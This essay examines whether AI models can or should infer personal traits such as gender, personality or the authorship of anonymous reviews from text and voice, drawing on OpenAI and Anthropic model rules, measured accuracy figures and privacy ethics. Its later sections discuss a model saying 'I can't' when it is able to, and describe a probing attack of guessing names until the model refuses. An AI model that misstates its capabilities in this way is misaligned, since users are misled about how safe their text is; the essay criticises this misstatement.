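| Definition | Nobody could determine the trait from the audio alone | Somebody could plausibly determine it from the audio alone |
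| Examples | Race, occupation or social class, religion, personality, politics, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference, criminal history | Accent, nationality |
| Possible harms | Unfair allocation of opportunities, demeaning portrayals | Surveillance, worse service for people with some voices |
| Trained response | Refuse | Answer with a hedge |

GPT-4o should refuse if a user asks how intelligent a speaker is, but if asked about the speaker's accent, it should say something like "they sound like they have a British accent". Correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. These figures combine both kinds of question, so they don't show whether the remaining mistakes were mostly guesses about intelligence or needless refusals to describe an accent.

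The categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. An accent is evidence of nationality but doesn't prove it, since someone who grew up in Leeds may have an Irish passport. A voice is also evidence of some traits in the "ungrounded" column, such as social class in Britain. The categories therefore seem to reflect how strong the evidence is, or how acceptable the question is, rather than whether a trait can be inferred at all.

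Hedging makes an answer more honest about its uncertainty, but it does little to prevent surveillance, the harm that OpenAI lists first for accent and nationality. Someone monitoring phone calls to find foreigners learns almost as much from "they sound British" as from "they are British".

OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for another rule in the same report. It trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, because this could threaten privacy and enable surveillance. The model should refuse even if the speaker is a celebrity whose voice it might recognise. After this training, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. The model may still name Abraham Lincoln when somebody recites "four score and seven years ago", because the words identify him. The reasons for this rule would still apply if the model became better at recognising voices.

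### Whether the same division fits text

A recording of speech contains words, so anyone who can infer a trait from a transcript can also infer it from the recording. For example, a caller who mentions a night shift on the children's ward has nearly stated an occupation. OpenAI's definition therefore works only if "audio content" means the sound of the voice and not what the person says. The same distinction cannot be made for text, because the evidence for a trait is in the message itself.

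The next table takes several of OpenAI's traits and recalls what experiments found when readers or models inferred them from text.

| Trait | Trained response for voices | Result for text |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Refuse | Models' scores usually correlate with self-reports at .1 to .3 on ordinary posts |
| Occupation | Refuse | GPT-4 matched 71.6% of the researchers' answers for Reddit users |
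| Gender | Refuse (for gender identity) | GPT-4 was right about 90.3% of Twitter users |
| Sexual orientation | Refuse | GPT-3.5 was right 67% of the time, against 93% for always answering "straight" |
| Nationality | Hedge | Llama 3.3 placed half of the Pakistani ChatGPT users in the wrong country |

Measured accuracy doesn't match OpenAI's division of traits. Gender is on the "refuse" side, but a model can infer it from a hundred tweets more reliably than Llama could identify a chatbot user as Pakistani. Accuracy also varies within each trait, depending on the text. A complaint about marking homework is strong evidence of the writer's occupation, while a toaster review provides almost no evidence of it.

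A list of traits therefore can't establish what a reader can or can't infer from text. A rule would have to consider the particular text if it is based on evidence, or who is asking and why if it is based on harm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic now tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has no equivalent of the two voice categories for text in its October 2025 edition. Several of its rules bear on trait inference, though:

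- Models must not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. Users and developers can't override this rule.
- When helping with decisions, models shouldn't discriminate on the basis of demographic details unless the law or the context requires it. A proof by "Maria" should get the same mark as an identical proof by "Mike".
- Models shouldn't make personal comments that nobody asked for. In one example, a user in traditional dress asks for dinner ideas, and OpenAI calls it presumptuous to suggest recipes based on the user's apparent culture.

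These rules don't settle whether a model may infer traits from somebody else's writing when a user supplies it. OpenAI lets models classify text that a user has provided, even when the result would otherwise count as sensitive. But models should use only material from that text and shouldn't infer missing parts of disallowed content. Labelling a colleague's emails "neurotic" classifies supplied text, but it also produces a personal fact that the emails don't state, so one could use the rules to defend either allowing or refusing it.

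OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an October 2026 revision clarified the guidance on memory and personalisation and retired most of the detailed style rules. Some of the 2025 examples may therefore no longer apply.

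Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on lists of forbidden answers. Privacy and freedom from undue surveillance are among the values Claude should weigh. When Claude declines a request, it should say so, though it needn't always explain why. It also shouldn't give a deliberately weak answer while pretending to do its best.

### Four meanings of "it cannot be inferred"

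People who say that a trait can't be inferred from a text may mean one of four things. To distinguish them, let p₀ be the trait's base rate and p the probability that this writer has the trait, given everything in the text.

**The text has no information about the trait.** Then p equals p₀, and even a perfect reader could do no better than someone who hadn't seen the text. This is hard to establish, because one reader's failure doesn't show that every reader would fail. When Staab and colleagues replaced place names in Reddit comments with asterisks, GPT-4 still matched the recorded location about 55% of the time, so the comments still contained information about location.

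**The text has too little information for a judgment about one person.** Here p differs from p₀, but not by enough to justify a decision. How much is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a correct inference does good worth b, and acting on a mistaken one does harm worth c. Acting is worthwhile on balance only if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

p > c / (b + c)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, an inference must have a more than 90% chance of being correct to be worth acting on. GPT models reading 200 Facebook updates correctly placed about 59% of people in the upper or lower half on a personality trait. At that accuracy, acting is worthwhile only if a mistake does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. An advertiser can easily meet this condition, but an employer deciding whom to dismiss can't.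 The claim that inferences are too inaccurate to act on is therefore often true for personality and ordinary posts.

**This reader can't extract the information.** In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the writer of 5.4% of the anonymous conference reviews, and Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55.5% of them. Anyone who had tested only DeepSeek could have concluded that a single review hardly ever identifies its writer. The difference also shows that p depends on what the reader already knows. Fable probably knew more about how these researchers write, just as a reader who knows Melbourne's traffic rules learns more from the words "hook turn".

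**The answer can't be certain.** Nearly every inference from style has a probability below 100%. When GPT-4 guessed the gender of Twitter users, it was wrong for roughly one in ten. Someone who wanted certainty about a particular user would have been right to reject its answer, but the guesses were far better than chance. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to withhold an answer, because the answer can be given as a probability, as in a weather forecast.

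People often make the mistake of proving one of these claims and concluding another. A critic may show that nobody can be certain of a writer's gender and conclude that writing reveals nothing about it. A company may find that its own model guesses traits badly and tell users that no model can infer theirs from their text. OpenAI's phrase about what audio can "determine" has the same ambiguity, since it could mean that audio contains no information about a trait, that it contains too little, or that the inference is uncertain.

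### The comparison with physiognomy

Some sceptics compare trait prediction with physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov criticised a study in which a program distinguished photographs of convicted criminals from those of other men with almost 90% accuracy. They pointed out that the labels recorded convictions, which depend on how police and courts treat people, and that the program might have been detecting facial expressions. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson extended the comparison to inferences from behaviour, which would include writing.

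Applied to text, the argument runs as follows:

1. A program learns whatever separates the groups in its training data.
2. What separates them is often circumstance, such as the topic or the way researchers collected the texts, and not the trait.
3. A high test score therefore doesn't show that the program has detected the trait.
4. Presenting the score as if it did gives stereotypes the authority of science.
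5. So nobody should build or use such programs, however well they score.

Research on text strongly supports the second and third steps. The usual differences between men's and women's language in blogs disappeared when Herring and Paolillo compared blogs of the same kind. A program trained to identify gender in fiction did barely better than chance on non-fiction. The correlation of .72 between a fine-tuned model's scores and people's conscientiousness may partly reflect the model's ability to tell firefighters from students.

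But the argument applies to some inferences more than others. Someone who infers from a hook turn that a commuter is in Melbourne is reasoning from something the writer did, without assuming that people from Melbourne have a special nature, and anyone can check the reasoning. People's posts are full of this kind of evidence, which faces rarely provide. Some stylistic cues also remain informative when the setting changes, as Brooke and Hirst found for native language.

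The comparison is therefore strongest for personality scores that a program derives from style and applies to a new kind of writing, and weakest for facts that a reader infers from content. Its fourth step raises a separate moral objection, that a program could encourage people to treat each other as stereotypes even if its predictions were accurate.

### Broken expectations

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the norms of its setting. She calls this fit "contextual integrity". For example, patients expect their doctor to tell a specialist about their symptoms but not to tell their employer. Whether a flow fits depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared.

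Suppose someone asks a forum for advice about debt, and a lender uses a model to infer their income and home city from the post. The forum's members share their troubles on the understanding that readers will use what they share to give advice. The lender has a different kind of information, for a different purpose, and the writer never agreed to either. If it is wrong to break a setting's norms without a good reason, the lender has done something wrong even if the inference is correct.

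It is hard to treat people as having disclosed facts that they didn't know they were revealing, and Wang and colleagues found that people are hardly better than chance at foreseeing what their posts reveal. One could object that no private information has flowed, since the writer published the post and the lender only thought about it. This would be persuasive if writers could foresee what readers would infer.

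A more difficult objection is that expectations change. If everyone learns that lenders profile forum posts, the practice might seem acceptable merely because it is common and expected. Nissenbaum's answer is to judge norms by the purpose of the setting as well as by habit. A debt forum exists so that people can get help. If profiling makes them afraid to describe their problems, it damages the forum, even when they expect to be profiled.

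### Harm from accurate and inaccurate inferences

Another argument against inferring traits is that an accurate inference can harm the person it describes. Some people would lose a job, a home or their safety if others learned their sexual orientation, religion or state of health. Those who make inferences that expose them therefore share responsibility for the harm.

People who act on inferred information bear some of the blame for the harm, but that doesn't excuse someone who supplies it and can foresee what they will do. A stronger defense of inference is that exposure isn't always harmful. A doctor who notices signs of depression in a patient's letter may help the patient. The argument therefore supports restrictions on particular traits, recipients and uses more than a general ban.

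Wrong inferences cause a different harm, because people suffer for traits they don't have. These mistakes affect some groups more than others. When Llama 3.3 inferred traits from ChatGPT histories, it misidentified half of the women as men. Even a model with high overall accuracy can be wrong about most members of a small group whose writing is unusual.

A person who misjudges applicants affects only the applicants they see. If many employers use the same model, it could misjudge the same applicant every time, so applying to another of them wouldn't help. This could happen for the same reason that most of a crowd of 181 readers judged a 16-year-old boy to be a girl. The concern remains even though better models will make fewer mistakes and human readers use stereotypes too.

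Better accuracy reduces the harm from errors but increases the harm from exposure. Suppose again that 70 out of 1,000 people have a trait, and that a detector is equally accurate for people with and without it.

| Accuracy | People with the trait exposed | People without it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 | 186 |
| 90% | 63 | 93 |
| 99% | 69 | 9 |

A government that wanted to punish everyone with the trait would find the last detector the most useful, because its accuracy would make those people easier to identify.

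### Whether a belief can itself wrong someone

The arguments so far concern what people do with information, but the philosopher Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if the believer never acts on it. In one of her cases, a waiter relies on statistics about Black diners in general to conclude that a particular Black diner will tip badly. Basu holds that the waiter wrongs the diner even if the statistics are correct and the diner does tip badly.

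She starts from the idea that we owe each other a certain kind of regard, as well as certain kinds of treatment. People care what their friends and neighbours think of them, and not only because of what those people might do. What we believe about someone is part of how we regard them. Believing something about a person only because of their group treats them as an object to predict, when we should relate to them as an individual. If this is right, such a belief can be morally wrong in itself.

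Critics have attacked several of these steps. Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), argues that people with racist beliefs usually make ordinary mistakes in reasoning, such as ignoring what they can see about the individual. If so, we can criticise the beliefs as badly supported, without a special moral rule for beliefs. Endre Begby, in *Doxastic Morality* (2018), doubts that moral considerations should govern belief. Another objection is that people can't simply choose what to believe. Basu's defenders can answer that we blame people for contempt and ingratitude, which they don't choose either.

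Basu's claim is harder to apply to language models, because it isn't clear that a model believes anything or regards anyone. If it doesn't, only the person who reads its output and forms the belief could be doing wrong. The claim also needs a limit, or harmless inferences would count as wrongs. It is plausible when someone infers that a writer is a man because the writer sounds technically skilled, since that inference relies on a generalisation about other people. It has little force against someone who works out a writer's age from a remark about the Berlin Wall, since that inference relies on what the writer said about their own life.

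A weaker version, which may be easier to accept, is that we should demand stronger evidence before adopting a belief that could seriously harm or insult someone, much as the formula above requires a higher probability when mistakes are worse. But this version permits the inference once the evidence is strong enough, so unlike Basu's claim, it can't explain why an accurate and well-supported inference would be morally wrong.

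### Why a ban shouldn't rest on impossibility

Suppose a journal had told its reviewers in 2023 that trying to identify them with a language model was pointless, because no model could do it from a single review. That would have been a reasonable summary of the evidence then, but by late 2026 it was false for many reviewers. A rule against identifying reviewers that rested only on this claim would have lost its justification when reviewers most needed the rule.

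A rule based on the reviewers' right to confidentiality would not have this problem. It would apply however accurately a model guesses, because a wrong name can harm an innocent person and the right name can expose the reviewer. European data-protection law similarly protects sensitive information about a person whether or not the information is correct.

Falsely claiming that such inference is impossible also causes harm. A whistleblower who believes that nobody can identify a writer from one document may publish something they would otherwise rewrite or keep private. The claim also discourages testing, since a company has little reason to measure an ability it says its model lacks.

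The claim that traits cannot be inferred can still be a good supporting reason for banning such inferences. Users should know when a model's personality scores are close to useless for judging one person. But a company that would refuse to provide even accurate scores should say so from the start. Otherwise, critics will reasonably ask it to lift the ban when the scores improve.

### Saying "I can't" for "I won't"

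In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI prefers "I can't" to "I won't" in some refusals. When a user asks for a graphic sex scene, OpenAI accepts the reply "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" but treats one beginning "Sorry, I won't" as a violation, because its tone might seem judgmental.

When a language model says it "can't" write a sex scene, it rarely misleads anyone, because users know that it is able to. They understand "can't" as "I'm not allowed to", as they would if a bank clerk said "I can't tell you your neighbour's balance". But users usually don't know what a model is able to infer about people from text. If someone pastes in an anonymous post, asks whether it gives away their identity, and is told "I can't identify people from their writing", they will probably conclude that the post is safe.

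OpenAI's own honesty rules give a reason to avoid that answer. By default, models shouldn't mislead users by stating falsehoods or by withholding information that would change the user's understanding. They should also be open about their capabilities. Under the same rules, refusing to answer is better than lying.

However, if a direct answer would reveal something that certain higher-ranking rules protect, the model should respond as though it didn't know. OpenAI's examples are confidential instructions and dangerous information, like confirmation that a mixture of chemicals makes a weapon. The privacy rule has the same rank as those rules, and OpenAI introduces its examples with "such as", which suggests there could be others, so it isn't clear whether a model could also pretend not to recognise a writer.

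A refusal can be honest without sounding judgmental. For example, a model can say, "I don't try to name anonymous reviewers, because journals promise them confidentiality. I can help you respond to the review." This leaves open whether the model could have identified the reviewer. It also avoids "I know who wrote this, but I won't say", which would tell the user that the model recognises the writer.

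For the same reason, a model should refuse in the same way whether or not it recognises the writer. If it refused only when it knew the answer, each refusal would reveal that it recognised the writer. A user could paste in a review, add "Was it Dr Lopez?", and try one name after another until the model refused instead of saying no. OpenAI discusses this kind of attack on confidential instructions and applies the same reasoning in its rule on private phone numbers. If a user asks whether someone's number starts with a 5, the model should decline to say either yes or no.

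### How often models refuse

Models have rarely refused to infer traits. When Staab and colleagues gave nine models the Reddit profiles in 2023, Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8%, and Google's refused 10.7%. Google's figure probably overstates how often its models refused for privacy reasons, because many of the comments they refused to analyse dealt with sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

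Three years later, models still rarely refused to name authors in the main tests by Desai and colleagues, although Fable declined to answer much more often in Claude Code. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in different products.

Both teams pressed the models to answer. Staab and colleagues asked for three guesses about each trait, and Desai and colleagues told models to give their best answer even when unsure. Models might refuse or hedge more often if a user asked casually. But anyone who wants to profile people can write an insistent prompt too, so these rates are a fair guide to how little refusals protect against a determined user.

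Written rules don't guarantee behaviour either. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its released models don't yet fully follow it.

### Three requests

When a user asks a chatbot to guess their age from their messages, none of the moral arguments against guessing has much force. The information goes back to the person it is about, and a wrong guess does little harm. The rule against unprompted personal comments doesn't apply, because the user asked. The reply "I can't know your age" is true only in the sense that the answer isn't certain. A better reply would give a wide age range and mention the clues behind it. The range should be wide because one human reader of 20 tweets is typically about seven years off. From the clues, the user would also learn what to remove before posting the same text elsewhere.

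ChatGPT would be especially misleading if it told this user that their age was impossible to estimate, because OpenAI already uses a separate model to predict whether accounts belong to people under 18. It does this to protect teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, and the company can apply them only if it has some idea who those users are.

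When an employer asks a model to screen employees' emails for neuroticism, the claim that the text has too little information is correct. Suppose the model's scores correlated at .3 with neuroticism, a high estimate for ordinary writing, and the employer flagged the tenth of employees with the highest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 22% of those flagged would be among the most neurotic tenth.

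If an employer asks a model to score employees' personalities from their work emails, the scores' weakness shouldn't be the only reason to refuse, because the employer could respond by collecting more emails or buying a better model. The employees wrote the emails to do their jobs, not to take a personality test. An accurate score could expose something close to a mental health problem, and somebody could lose a promotion because of an inaccurate one. A model should decline because of these harms and add that the scores would be unreliable. It could still help the employer run an anonymous survey about stress at work, which would let employees choose what to disclose.

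If an author asks a model who reviewed their paper, the answer "I can't tell" would often be false, at least for a model like Fable and a reviewer who has published a lot. It would be true for a reviewer the model has never encountered. But the norm against naming the reviewer is unusually clear, because the reviewer agreed to write on condition of anonymity. An author with a grudge may also be able to retaliate.

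Fable usually refuses to name Reddit users because naming the wrong person could cause harm. That is a good reason while errors are common, but it becomes weaker as models improve. The promise of confidentiality remains a good reason to refuse even if the model would always name the right person. An editor investigating whether someone had reviewed their own paper under a false name would have a stronger case for asking, but the editor can check the journal's records and doesn't need a guess from the prose.
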